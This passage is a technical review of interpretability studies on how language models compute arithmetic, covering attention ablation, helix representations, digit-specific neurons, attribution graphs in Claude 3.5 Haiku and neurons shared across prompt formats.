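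Llama 3 8B looks less tidy. Its neurons mix rules about ranges, digits and remainders, many fit their rules only loosely, and the model makes mistakes that an exact method wouldn't. These features make a clean remainder algorithm unlikely, but a noisy version of some general method could produce all of them. One test would be to check whether the rules cover the possibilities systematically, for instance whether there are neurons for all seven remainders after division by 7 or only for a few. Without such a test, "bag of heuristics" is a fair description of the neurons but much less well supported as a claim about the method they carry out together.

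The labels also describe when a neuron is active, but not how its input comes to depend on the answer. For some rules, this dependence is easy to explain. Neuron 9988 in layer 30 promotes multiples of 13 in multiplication, and a product is a multiple of 13 whenever one of its operands is. Addition has no such shortcut, because the remainder of a sum depends on both operands. Yet about four in five of the addition labels in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* concern the sum rather than an operand. The model must therefore combine the operands before or at the input to these neurons, possibly through a more orderly procedure. Baeumel and colleagues argue in *Modular Arithmetic* that the neurons form separate groups for the units, tens and hundreds of the answer. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis of Llama 3 8B also leaves open how models that read numbers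 one digit at a time do arithmetic. This matters because the methods people learn at school require separate digits.

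## How little movement between positions is enough (Mamidanna and colleagues, 2025)

Nikankin and colleagues found that the operands seem to be first brought together at "=", which suggests that Llama 3 8B could add without most of its attention. In *All for One*, presented at EMNLP in November 2025, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues tested how much attention they could remove before the model stopped getting sums right. They included sums with three operands, such as 42 + 20 − 15. Working in stages could help with these, because the model could calculate 62 at the "20" and carry only that result forward.

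For A + B + C, attention needs to move the operands in only two of the 32 layers, and only to the last position. This result holds up well for most plain expressions, but not for word problems or code.

### Averaging away the other numbers

To keep the early layers from combining numbers, the team used context-aware mean ablation. It lets the first $L_{wait}$ layers run, then replaces the residual stream at each position with an average over other prompts of the same kind that have the same token there:

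$$\tilde{x}_t = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim P(x \mid x_t)}\left[m(x', t, L_{wait})\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $m(x', t, L_{wait})$ is the residual stream at that position after $L_{wait}$ layers on prompt $x'$. For the "20" in 42 + 20 − 15, the average is taken over prompts that begin "7 + 20", "91 + 20" and so on, so it keeps information about the 20 and its place in the calculation but not about the 42. Ordinary mean ablation would average over every number that could appear there and lose the 20 as well. At the last position all the operands vary, so the average keeps information about the type of calculation but not the specific numbers.

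The team also tried four simpler replacements, and none of them got a single sum right.

| What each position receives instead | Probable reason for failure, according to the team |
|---|---|
| The token's starting vector | Later layers never normally receive such vectors |
| An average over prompts of random tokens | The same |
| The result of attending only to itself and the start-of-text token | No sign that the token belongs to a calculation |
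| The result of running the token as a prompt of its own | The same |

The last two are informative, because they preserve each number and remove only its contact with other positions. Early attention must therefore do something useful, probably telling each position what kind of calculation it belongs to. Context-aware mean ablation supplies this through the average. So it is only the operand values that can wait. The experiment can't show when the operator reaches the last position, because the average contains it from the start. (In Nikankin and colleagues' circuit, the head that attends to the operator is in layer 2.)

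### Limiting what the last position reads

The averaging has to start at the first layer and continue without a break, so it can't restrict only a few layers in the middle. To restrict those, Mamidanna and colleagues used attention-based peeking, which edits the attention mask. Setting a position's match score to minus infinity before the softmax gives that position a weight of zero. In any layer, the experimenter can let a position attend to everything before it or only to itself.

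Every position can also still attend to the start-of-text token, because blocking it ruined performance. Attention heads often put much of their weight on this token. It comes first and is the same in every prompt, so it can't carry information about the operands.

The search on A + B + C had three steps. The team first lengthened the waiting period, and found that Llama 3 8B kept nearly all its accuracy with 15 waiting layers but collapsed with 16. They then stopped every position except the last from attending to any other, which did not reduce accuracy. Finally, they reduced the number of layers in which the last position could attend to the others, and found that two layers were enough.

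| Layers | Last position | All other positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | averaged: type of calculation only | averaged: own token and type of calculation |
| 15–16 | reads every position | read only themselves |
| 17–31 | reads only itself | read only themselves |

Replacing averaging with peeking works poorly in the earliest layers. When Mamidanna and colleagues started the transfer stage at or before layer 6, accuracy fell, presumably because the operand positions did not yet contain enough context.

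### What the reduced model still gets right

Operands ranged from 0 to 100. The "kept" columns show faithfulness, which here means the share of the full model's correct answers that the reduced model also gets right. All numbers in the table are percentages.

| Task | Llama 3 8B, full model | Kept | Llama 3.1 8B, full model | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| A + B − C | 93.2 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 97.4 |
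| A − B + C | 29.6 | 31.2 | 97.7 | 96.7 |
| A − B − C | 74.8 | 99.5 | 95.6 | 98.3 |
| A + B | 96.2 | 85.4 | 95.3 | 77.1 |
| A − B | 89.9 | 98.7 | 51.8 | 88.9 |
| A × B | 93.7 | 71.0 | 73.7 | 50.3 |
| A ÷ B | 96.6 | 88.7 | 81.4 | 77.9 |

The 31.2% for A − B + C is low, but Llama 3 8B can barely do that task in the first place. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that the model has no consistent method for it. Judging by its accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B does have one, and the same two layers are enough in that model.

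The losses on multiplication are consistent with Nikankin and colleagues' circuits, where multiplication needed by far the most heads. More surprisingly, A + B loses more than A + B + C, possibly because of the prompt format. The two-operand prompts contain no spaces and end at "=", whereas the prompts used for the search end with a separate space token. When the question is "The sum of 42 and 34 is", the reduced model keeps 100%.

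The team also tested the two layers in the otherwise intact Llama 3 8B by blocking the last position from attending to the others in one layer at a time. Blocking layer 15 caused a large drop on every task, and blocking layer 16 hurt all but two. Blocking layer 13 also hurt A − B + C and A − B − C, although the reduced model keeps 99.5% on A − B − C without that layer's attention. The paper doesn't explain this. Layer 13 may bring in information about the operators that is preserved by averaging but lost when attention is blocked.

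A separate study puts the end of the transfer at the same layer. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, gave Llama 3 8B three-digit additions and switched off all attention, at every position, from a chosen layer upwards. Starting at layer 17 preserved at least 99.9% of the correct answers, while starting at layer 16 left almost none. (Yan numbers the layers from 1, so these are layers 18 and 17 in that paper.)

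Yan's other test fits less well. Yan overwrites the residual stream with values from another sum, either at the last position or at all the others, and checks whether the model gives the other sum's answer. If one operand arrives in layer 15 and the other in layer 16, neither patch should work between those layers, because each would mix operands from the two sums. Yan reports instead that one patch starts working as soon as the other stops. On those prompts, a single layer may move nearly all the operand information to the last position.

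### Three heads for three operands

Mamidanna and colleagues repeatedly removed whichever of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16 mattered least to the reduced model. On A + B + C, keeping five heads preserved 95.5% accuracy. The last three heads left were 16.21, 15.13 and 15.3, which attend to the first, second and third operand respectively. Accuracy was 64.5% with these three alone and fell to 8.5% when 15.13 was removed. Nikankin and colleagues had already found that heads 16.21 and 15.13 read the first and second operands of two-operand sums, so the model seems to reuse them for three-operand sums and add a third head.

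The heads' roles are less clearly separated on A + B − C, which needs eight heads to reach 95%. Removing head 15.3, the supposed head for the third operand, lowered accuracy only from 91.5% to 83.5%.

The reduced model might have used a route that the full model doesn't, so the team repeated the removals in the full model. On A + B + C, the same five heads in these layers preserved 98.8%. The correct answer also becomes readable at about layer 24 in both models. These results support the view that the two models work in the same way, at least as far as these heads are concerned.

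### Older models, word problems and code

Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J have less distinct stages. They can wait for only about 11 layers before performance drops badly, and they need a longer transfer. The team chose layers 9 to 15 for Pythia and 9 to 16 for GPT-J. These ranges overlap with the attention stage in Stolfo and colleagues' map. Even with the longer transfer, the reduced models kept only 44% to 79% of the correct answers on the four basic operations.

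The wording of the prompt matters far more. Mamidanna and colleagues tested the Llama 3 8B subgraph, which they had found using A + B + C, on prompts that ask for a sum or difference in other ways. The full model answered at least 99% of these prompts correctly.

| Prompt (addition version) | Addition kept | Subtraction kept |
|---|---|---|
| "The sum of 42 and 34 is" | 100% | 100% |
| "What is the sum of 42 and 34? Answer:" | 100% | 100% |
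| "If you add 42 to 34, you will get" | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| "John has 42 cookies. Jane has 34 cookies. Together they have" | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| "a = 42; b = 34; print(a + b) # should print" | 0.1% | 2.0% |

Mamidanna and colleagues infer that word problems and code need additional components to understand the text. That may be right, but the averages come from prompts with the same wording, so they should already contain whatever the early layers work out about the story apart from its numbers. The numbers may instead reach the last position by an indirect route, which the subgraph does not allow. In the code prompt, for example, the 42 could move first to the "a" inside the brackets and from there to the last position. The numbers could also move in other layers. Searching again on these prompts with different waiting and transfer periods would test whether they move in other layers, but not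 whether they take an indirect route.

### Partial sums

The A + B + C result shows that the model doesn't need to add A and B at an earlier position before adding C. Mamidanna and colleagues take this as evidence that the model doesn't do so, but the intact model might still calculate 62 at the "20" and use it as a second way to get the answer.

Testing that requires an intervention on the intact model. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, used two-step problems in which $a = k \pm b$ and $b$ is itself a sum or difference of two digits. Merin took residual stream values from a partner problem and substituted them, in every layer, at the five positions between the equation for $b$ and the token before the answer. If those positions carried $b$, the answer should have changed to match. It did in 0.2–0.3% of pairs, compared with 88–90% for the same substitution at an operand's own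 token. This is better evidence than the subgraph provides that models don't pass an intermediate result along, although the problems have a different form.

*Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models* (Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues, 2025) reports representations of partial sums, which at first seems to conflict with these results. The study covered three-operand problems in Pythia 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, MPT-7B and OPT-6.7B, but the researchers looked for partial sums only in Pythia 12B. They used prompts of the form "a + b + c = d. x + y + z =", where the first equation is a worked example, and applied early decoding at every layer and position to check whether the top token was a partial sum from the example. They found a + b in at most about a fifth of prompts and b + c in at most about a quarter, mostly in late layers at the two "=" signs.

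This is consistent with calculation at the last position. A decoder predicts a next token at every position, so the example's "=" is the last position of its own sum, where the model has to predict d. Partial sums at the "b" would be a problem for the last-position account, but the readout mainly detects them elsewhere.

The partial sums may not be steps in a calculation either. Adding from left to right does not require b + c, and a partial sum from the example serves no purpose at the second "=". All the numbers lie between 1 and 20, so some matches will be coincidences. Merin also points out that a general mixture of the inputs makes many combinations of them readable at once, whether or not the model needs them.

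Polyakov and colleagues conclude that the example's partial sums don't help with the new problem. Information from the example reaches the final "=" in the middle layers, before the partial sums appear. They think this information mostly concerns the format of the answer. The best evidence comes from a single vector averaged over many examples with different operations. Adding it to prompts without an example raised Pythia 12B's accuracy on numerals from 48.6% to 64.3%, as much as a real example did. In Llama 3.1 8B it recovered only about half of the gain. Their comparison of damaged examples is less convincing because both kinds of damage were severe. On prompts that Pythia solves only with an example, accuracy was 37.4% when the example's result was wrong and 30.6% when the result was in the wrong format.

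A model can still work in stages at the last position, one layer after another. *Memory or Reasoning?* reports that models solving mixed expressions gather the information at the last position without working step by step across tokens. For some expressions, however, it reports that the final result depends on an intermediate result produced at that position. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, the intermediate result became the top token in 63.6% of the expressions that LLaMA 3.2-3B solved, though the paper doesn't specify the position. Its linear probes found intermediate results much earlier, after layer 0. When the intermediate result is a sum, this is weak evidence that the model calculated it, because a linear probe can add two copied operands itself.

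All of these prompts ask for the answer immediately. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), DeepSeek V3 received a row of meaningless dots before it had to answer, and intermediate values became readable at the dots' positions. Each dot comes after the whole question, so information from every operand is available there, just as it is at "=". The model may therefore calculate only at the last position in short prompts because no other position comes after all the numbers.

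## Other accounts of what the MLP layers compute

The rules that Nikankin and colleagues found do not explain how the model combines the operands. Three other accounts address this. In the first, the model represents numbers as angles and adds them. In the second, separate groups of neurons handle the units, tens and hundreds. In the third, from a study of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, one pathway estimates the size of a sum while another works out its last digit.

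The three accounts are more similar than they sound, but they seem to differ on the tens digit, and an experiment could settle that.

### Numbers as angles

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent a number as a point on a helix. They examined sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. At the number's own token, they model the residual stream as

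$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

The periods $T$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the matrix $C$ converts the nine values in the brackets into a vector of the right length. The first value grows steadily with the number. Each cosine and sine pair gives the number a position on a circle, and that position repeats every $T$ numbers, so 6, 16 and 36 all have the same angle on the circle with period 10.

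To add two numbers, the model would only have to add their angles, which Kantamneni and Tegmark call the "Clock" algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks. For 36 + 59, the angles in degrees are:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 180 | 180 | odd |
| 5 | 72 | 288 | 360, or 0 | divisible by 5 |
| 10 | 216 | 324 | 540, or 180 | ends in 5 |
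| 100 | 129.6 | 212.4 | 342 | last two digits are 95 |

Nothing here carries a 1 from the units to the tens. The circle with period 100 takes care of that by itself.

The other circles are needed because neighbouring numbers on the last one are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise could turn its answer of 95 into 94. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same weakness in a small network that learned addition on a clock face. A single circle gives the right answer the highest score but scores its neighbours almost as high, so the network uses several circles at once.

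An idealised readout shows how this works. Score each candidate answer $c$ by how well it matches the summed angles:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{T} \cos\frac{2\pi(a + b - c)}{T}$$

For 36 + 59, the answer 95 scores 4 and its neighbour 94 scores only 1.1, because the two numbers are far apart on the circles with short periods. The next-highest scores are 3.8, for 85 and 105, which match 95 on three circles and differ from it by 36 degrees on the fourth.

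Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the circles protect the model against errors. A straight line closely fitted GPT-J's number representations ($R^2$ = 0.997), but adding numbers along that line gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100. GPT-J itself got more than 80% right.

### How much the helix explains

A curve can fit a model's activations well even if the model doesn't use it, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their helix by patching it into GPT-J. They ran the model on a prompt with the wrong first operand, replaced the residual stream at that operand with the helix fit for the right one, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. Here are the best results over all layers.

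| What they patched in | Rise in the logit |
|---|---|
| The model's own activation | 8.34 |
| Helix (nine values) | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine main directions of variation in the data | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix recovered 86% of the full effect. It still outperformed the main directions of variation on numbers left out of the fit, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the result isn't just due to a flexible formula. Removing the helix from the residual stream hurt performance about as much as removing the whole vector. However, the helix did worse than the main directions of variation on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. The model probably also represents numbers in other ways that matter more for these tasks.

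The team then traced the addition through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and MLP layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits. This fits well with the findings of Stolfo and colleagues, where the effects linked to the result peaked at layers 19 and 20.

The team examined each neuron's preactivation, the weighted sum it computes before applying its nonlinear function. When they kept only 4,587 of GPT-J's neurons (about 1%) and set the rest to their averages, the model still solved 80% of the prompts. The preactivations of these neurons vary periodically with the two operands and with their sum, most often with the same periods as the helix. When the team replaced the preactivations with fitted waves, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real ones.

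The main gap is the step that combines two helices into one. To add angles, a network can use identities such as

$$\cos(x + y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

which require it to multiply one operand's values by the other's. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the MLP layers do something of this kind, but they couldn't isolate the calculation. So the evidence supports helices going in and a helix coming out, with the Clock as a plausible guess about what happens between them.

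The evidence is also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the three models at addition. Its operands fit a helix, but the helix for the sum explains less of what happens at the last position. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses a modified method, possibly because it has gated MLP layers, in which each neuron multiplies two values computed from its input.

A Fourier transform of the number representations shows peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, but Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Convergent Evolution* that such peaks don't imply that the model has learned remainders. They found the same peaks in plain counts of how often each number occurs in text, with no model involved. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a higher peak at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, but a linear classifier could not read the last digit from the LSTM's representations at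 all. Large pretrained transformers do pass this classifier test. The peaks therefore add rather little to the case for the helix, which rests on the patching results.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, have since filled in part of the picture for Llama 3.1 8B. They located the step at MLP layer 18: just before it, they could swap an operand at the last position and get the matching answer, and just after it they could swap the result instead. In that layer they identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, that fall into separate clusters. Each cluster computes the sum for one period, and each neuron writes to the circle that matches its own pattern of activity. (The model reuses these neurons for questions about months and weekdays.)

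The team also turned the angles at layer 18 towards a different sum, and the model's output changed to the new number. However, the intervention needed features ten times their normal size, so other parts of the network probably contribute too. The result still makes the helix account more convincing for the model where it had looked weakest.

### Separate neurons for each digit

Baeumel and colleagues argue in *Modular Arithmetic* that Llama 3 8B processes digits separately, with one group of MLP neurons for each digit of the answer, even though it has a single token for a number like 347.

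They selected the neurons with the Fisher score, which compares how much a neuron's activation varies between classes of prompt with how much it varies within them. To score a neuron for the units position, they sorted 1,000 sums by their pair of units digits. For example, 347 + 231 and 217 + 651 both belong to the class 7 and 1. With $n_c$ prompts in class $c$, the score is

$$F = \frac{\sum_c n_c(\mu_c - \mu)^2}{\sum_c n_c\,\sigma_c^2}$$

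where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the mean and variance of the activation in that class and $\mu$ is the overall mean. A neuron scores high if its activation depends on the units digits and hardly changes with the others. All operands and answers had three digits, and none of these sums needed a carry.

In Llama 3 8B, an average of 60% of the neurons in each relevant MLP layer belong to one of the three groups for addition. The groups overlap little, and at stricter thresholds the overlap is below 2%.

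The test replaced one group's activations with those from another sum. For 347 + 231, the model should answer 578. If the units-digit group in layers 15 to 24 receives its activations from 261 + 512 = 773, the answer should change to 573, taking only its last digit from the other sum. The table shows how often the top answer changed to exactly the intended number over 200 pairs of additions.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
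|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

For subtraction, the rates ranged from 7.5% to 64%. Random changes would almost never produce the one intended number out of hundreds, so the groups have some control over single digits, though it is far from complete, especially in the 70B model. Baeumel and colleagues tried several thresholds for each group and report the best, which somewhat inflates the results.

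Swapping the units group in Llama 3 8B lowered the probability of the original answer by 79 percentage points and raised that of the intended answer by 31. Another 11 points went to the answer that took both its tens and its units from the other sum. Together, the seven possible mixtures of the two answers' digits gained 49 points. The other 30 went to numbers that aren't a mixture of the two answers, which we wouldn't expect if the digit groups were independent.

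Baeumel and colleagues tested carries separately. They took activations for the units group from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, and patched them into 347 + 231. The answer could then be 572 if only the units digit changed, or 582 if the patch also transferred the carry. Answers without the carry gained much more probability than answers with it, so some other part of the model must handle carries. This account therefore omits a fairly important part of addition, since most sums of three-digit numbers need at least one carry.

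The results differed for Gemma 2 9B, which reads and writes numbers one digit at a time. Right after "=", it only has to produce the hundreds digit. The team found a large group for that digit, a smaller one for the tens digit in a few layers, and none for the units digit. They suggest that the tens group detects whether a carry will change the hundreds digit.

### Two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku

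Researchers studying Claude 3.5 Haiku trained a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute for the MLP layers made of very many units called features. They examined features instead of neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Only a few features are active at a time, and each should have one recognisable meaning. For a particular prompt, a graph shows how the active features influence one another and the output.

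For 36 + 59, the graph splits into pathways that run side by side:

| Stage | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the operands | about 36, about 60 | ends in 6, ends in 9 |
| Combining them | something near 36 plus something near 60 | 6 plus 9 in the last place |
| Result | the sum is near 92 | the sum ends in 5 |

Suppose that "near 92" covers the numbers from 87 to 97 (the exact limits are invented). The only number in that range that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together give the answer. The full graph also has a pathway of medium precision between these two.

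The features in the middle row work like entries in a table of one-digit sums. There is a mathematical reason why such a stage has to exist. Before its nonlinear function, a feature adds up separate contributions from the two operands. If $f(a, b)$ is that total, then

$$f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. A feature meant to detect "the sum is 5" would need both terms on the left to be positive, but then at least one term on the right is positive too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A feature can't detect a sum in general directly from the operands. It needs an intermediate stage that detects particular pairs. This constraint doesn't bind the gated neurons in Llama, which multiply two such totals, and that might help to explain how 28 of them can compute sums within a single layer.

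Interventions largely confirmed the graph. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit pathway shut down but the size estimate survived. The model answered 98, as would be expected if 9 + 9 had replaced 6 + 9 in the last place. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, where the same logic predicts 92.

The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, it was active where a measurement that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was active in academic references too. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and a model can get the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A memorised year probably wouldn't change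 in this way, so the model seems to calculate it.

When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the graph doesn't show this procedure.

### What the graph leaves out

The graph takes the model's attention patterns as given. It can show that information about "ends in 6" moved from the 36 to the last position, but not why a head attended to the 36. The interventions also held the patterns fixed, so they don't show whether suppressing a feature would have changed which positions later heads attended to. The pathways therefore describe what happens to the operands after the heads have read them, and they don't replace the experiments that located those heads. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method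 to explain attention patterns.

A second concern is whether the features match how the model itself computes. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, applied the method to GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should continue with a number above 11. Earlier work had found neurons that favour years later than the one in the prompt, but some of the most influential transcoder features behaved differently. One simply favoured large numbers, and would support 62 even when the war began in 1790. The team had picked its features from a single prompt, which could explain some of the difference. Still, the result suggests that a transcoder can divide up a calculation differently from the model it imitates, so the neat split in Haiku may be partly a product of the method.

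### Rivals or different levels?

The Clock and the bag of heuristics are easier to reconcile than *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) suggests. It lists the Clock as evidence that models run an algorithm, and the bag of heuristics as the opposing view. But a neuron that follows the circle with period 10 and peaks at 5 is most active when the sum ends in 5. That neuron would also match a rule about the last digit, belong to Baeumel and colleagues' units group, and look like part of the last-digit pathway in Haiku.

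Baeumel and colleagues found some direct evidence of this overlap. Among the neurons with the highest scores in Llama 3 8B, one in the units group responds to even answers, and one in the hundreds group responds to answers from 900 to 999. Both would count as rules in Nikankin and colleagues' sense. This was a small check by eye, and the second match was nearly guaranteed, because "from 900 to 999" and "the hundreds digit is 9" mean the same thing.

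According to *Close enough?* (2026), a 2024 study of a fine-tuned GPT-2 XL also found that the model combines a rough size with an exact remainder. The MLP layers approximated the size of the answer with low-frequency waves, while the attention layers handled remainders with high-frequency ones. In this account, attention does more of the calculation than in the others.

Some of the differences between these accounts are real, though. The helix has no circle with period 8, so it can't explain the neuron in Llama 3 8B that responds to differences divisible by 8. The accounts also rest on different models. Most of the evidence for the Clock comes from GPT-J, and Haiku may well do something else.

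The accounts disagree most clearly about the tens digit. If each digit has its own neurons, changing the last digit should leave the tens digit alone. If the model instead combines a last digit with an estimate of the answer's size, it should choose the nearest number that ends in the new digit. Suppose an intervention on 347 + 231 = 578 changes only the information about the last digit, so that the answer has to end in 1. The first account predicts 571, while the second predicts 581, because 581 is 3 away from 578 and 571 is 7 away. The Clock also predicts 581, because 81 is closer to 78 than 71 is on the circle with period 100.

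The published interventions on Haiku don't distinguish the two predictions, because a change from 95 to 98 fits both. The carry test in Llama 3 8B is more informative. In its example, 572 is 6 away from the original answer and 582 is 4 away, yet answers like 572 gained more. This favours separate digits, but only slightly, because the two distances are similar and the result is an average over 200 pairs whose distances vary. Sorting those pairs by which candidate is nearer would be a much better test and wouldn't need new interventions.

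## Do the same components serve word problems, code and other tasks?

Nearly all the evidence about the MLP layers comes from bare sums such as "36 + 59 =", which people seldom type. In LLaMA 2, the heads that matter for simple sums also matter for word problems. But in Llama 3 8B, the two attention layers that are enough for plain expressions are not enough for word problems or code, so how the model moves the numbers to the last position seems to depend on the format. The calculation that follows could still be the same across formats.

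Three studies from 2026 suggest that largely the same components serve these tasks, at least in Llama 3 models. In Llama 3 8B, many of the same late neurons matter for symbols, code and word problems. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small group of neurons that matters for plain addition also helps the model work out which month comes six months after August. The evidence is weaker that each neuron does the same job in every format, or that arithmetic is as separate from grammar as one of the studies concludes.

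### One calculation in three formats

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* covers the base models Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B. The team wrote each calculation as an expression, as Python code and as a short word problem. The prompts differ in length, but all stop just before the answer, which is always a single token. For each operation and format, the team took 200 prompts that the model answers correctly. They used half to rank the neurons from layer 16 upwards and kept the rest for testing.

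The team used attribution patching to pick 2,000 candidate neurons in each layer, then ranked these by their average effect under full activation patching. In the first step, a neuron's score was its average estimated effect plus one standard deviation. Adding the standard deviation favours neurons with inconsistent effects, although the team chose this score to favour strong and consistent ones. For example, a neuron whose effect is always 1 scores 1, while a neuron with the same average whose effect is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the rest scores 2. This may do little harm, since the score affects only the choice of candidates, and a neuron that follows a narrow rule should matter only on some prompts anyway.

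The team took the top neurons from each of the three formats' rankings and divided the number in all three lists by the number in at least one. This overlap peaks at 50 to 100 neurons per layer and falls as the lists get longer. The team infers that the formats share a small core of neurons, while other neurons matter more in one format than in the others. The early peak is informative because the overlap must reach 1 once the lists include every neuron.

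For addition in Llama 3 8B, the shared set that the team later labeled has 784 neurons. If it comes from the top 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, as the method suggests, about a quarter of each format's 3,200 neurons are on the lists for all three formats. Three random lists of that length would share less than one neuron on average.

The overlap between tasks can easily exceed that of random lists, though, because some late neurons probably matter whenever the answer is a number. In GPT-J, Stolfo and colleagues found that the neurons important for arithmetic overlap more than chance with those important for retrieving a number from the prompt. Ranking the neurons on prompts that only require copying a number would show how much of the shared core is involved in calculation.

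The team also tested the shared neurons by leaving them unchanged while setting the other late neurons to their average activations. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness came close to the full model's when they built the shared set from the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer, but it rose more gradually for multiplication and division. Disabling only the shared neurons quickly lowered faithfulness, while disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect. Linear probe results are also consistent with shared components, since in Llama 3 8B the answer first becomes readable at layer 19 in all three formats.

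Both interventions left the attention heads and the first 16 layers intact, so the shared neurons are enough only if the rest of the network has already processed the story or code and passed them the right information. This is compatible with the two-layer attention route failing on those formats, because the numbers could reach the same neurons by different routes. The team also calculated faithfulness from the same logit ratio as Nikankin and colleagues, so a circuit can score high and still give wrong answers.

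### Do the neurons keep their rules?

A neuron could matter in all three formats and still do something different in each. To check this, the team matched the shared neurons to Nikankin and colleagues' rules separately for each format. They grouped the rules into families, such as "range of the answer" or "remainder of an operand", and compared the families each neuron matched across formats. In Llama 3 8B, an average of 30.6% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same families in all three formats.

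| Operation | Same families in all formats | Expected by chance | Mean overlap between two formats | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% | 0.49 | 0.18 |

The chance values come from shuffling the labels among the neurons. Agreement is well above chance throughout, but the high overlap of 0.76 for multiplication is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, since shuffled labels already give 0.57. Exact agreement is lower in the smaller models, averaging 23% in the 3B model and 17% in the 1B model.

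The exact match is strict because one extra family in one format is enough to break it, and a neuron can gain or lose a family when its score moves between 0.59 and 0.61. But it is lenient about differences between rules in the same family. A neuron that responds to sums from 240 to 270 in symbols and from 500 to 530 in code would pass, because both rules belong to the same family. The study doesn't report how often the rule itself stays the same across formats.

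For addition, the labels describing the answer vary less across formats than those describing an operand. The shared neurons received 808 labels for digit patterns in the sum with symbolic prompts, 800 with code and 758 with word problems. They received 167 labels for the range of an operand with symbolic prompts, 96 with code and 175 with word problems. One would expect this if the formats present the operands differently but the model produces the answer in much the same way.

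### Repairing a wrong answer with a right one

Models often solve a problem in one format and fail it in another. Llama 3 8B gets 96.9% of the test multiplications right in Python, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in word problems. For the 1B model, the figures are 73.3%, 21.0% and 48.2%.

The team collected up to 600 such cases for each operation and each pair of formats. They ran the prompt that the model fails and, at the last position, replaced the shared neurons' activations with those from when the model solved the same problem in the other format. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected over 97% of the wrong answers to additions and subtractions in symbols. It corrected 80% to 85% of the multiplications. For divisions, it corrected about 90% when the activations came from word problems, but the results were less stable when they came from code. Patching random neurons corrected almost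 none.

The team concludes that the model fails because a shared circuit is in a different state, not because the format uses a different circuit. But the patch may have carried the answer over from the successful run, so that the failing run did not have to calculate anything. In the successful run, many of these neurons directly promote the right answer. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so an activation from the Python prompt adds the same vector to the residual stream in the symbolic prompt. The answer becomes readable at layer 19, and the patch covers all the late layers, well past that point.

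If so, the patch would correct almost any earlier fault. For example, if an attention head delivers the wrong operand in the symbolic prompt, the late neurons will have the wrong activations. Replacing those activations fixes the answer, even though the fault lies in the head. Describing such a failure as "a different activation state" would be accurate but wouldn't explain it.

The study describes a relevant control, in which the activations come from a problem with different operands, but reports results only for matched operands and for random neurons. Results from that control would show whether activations from any solved problem help, for example by putting the neurons into a generally useful state. They couldn't rule out that the patch carries the answer, because a patch from another problem would then carry that problem's answer and also fail.

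A more direct test would patch only layers 16 to 18, before the answer becomes readable. If the failing run still recovered, it must have done the rest of the calculation itself. A useful comparison would patch the same number of important neurons that the formats don't share. If those corrected just as many answers, the repair would be little evidence of sharing.

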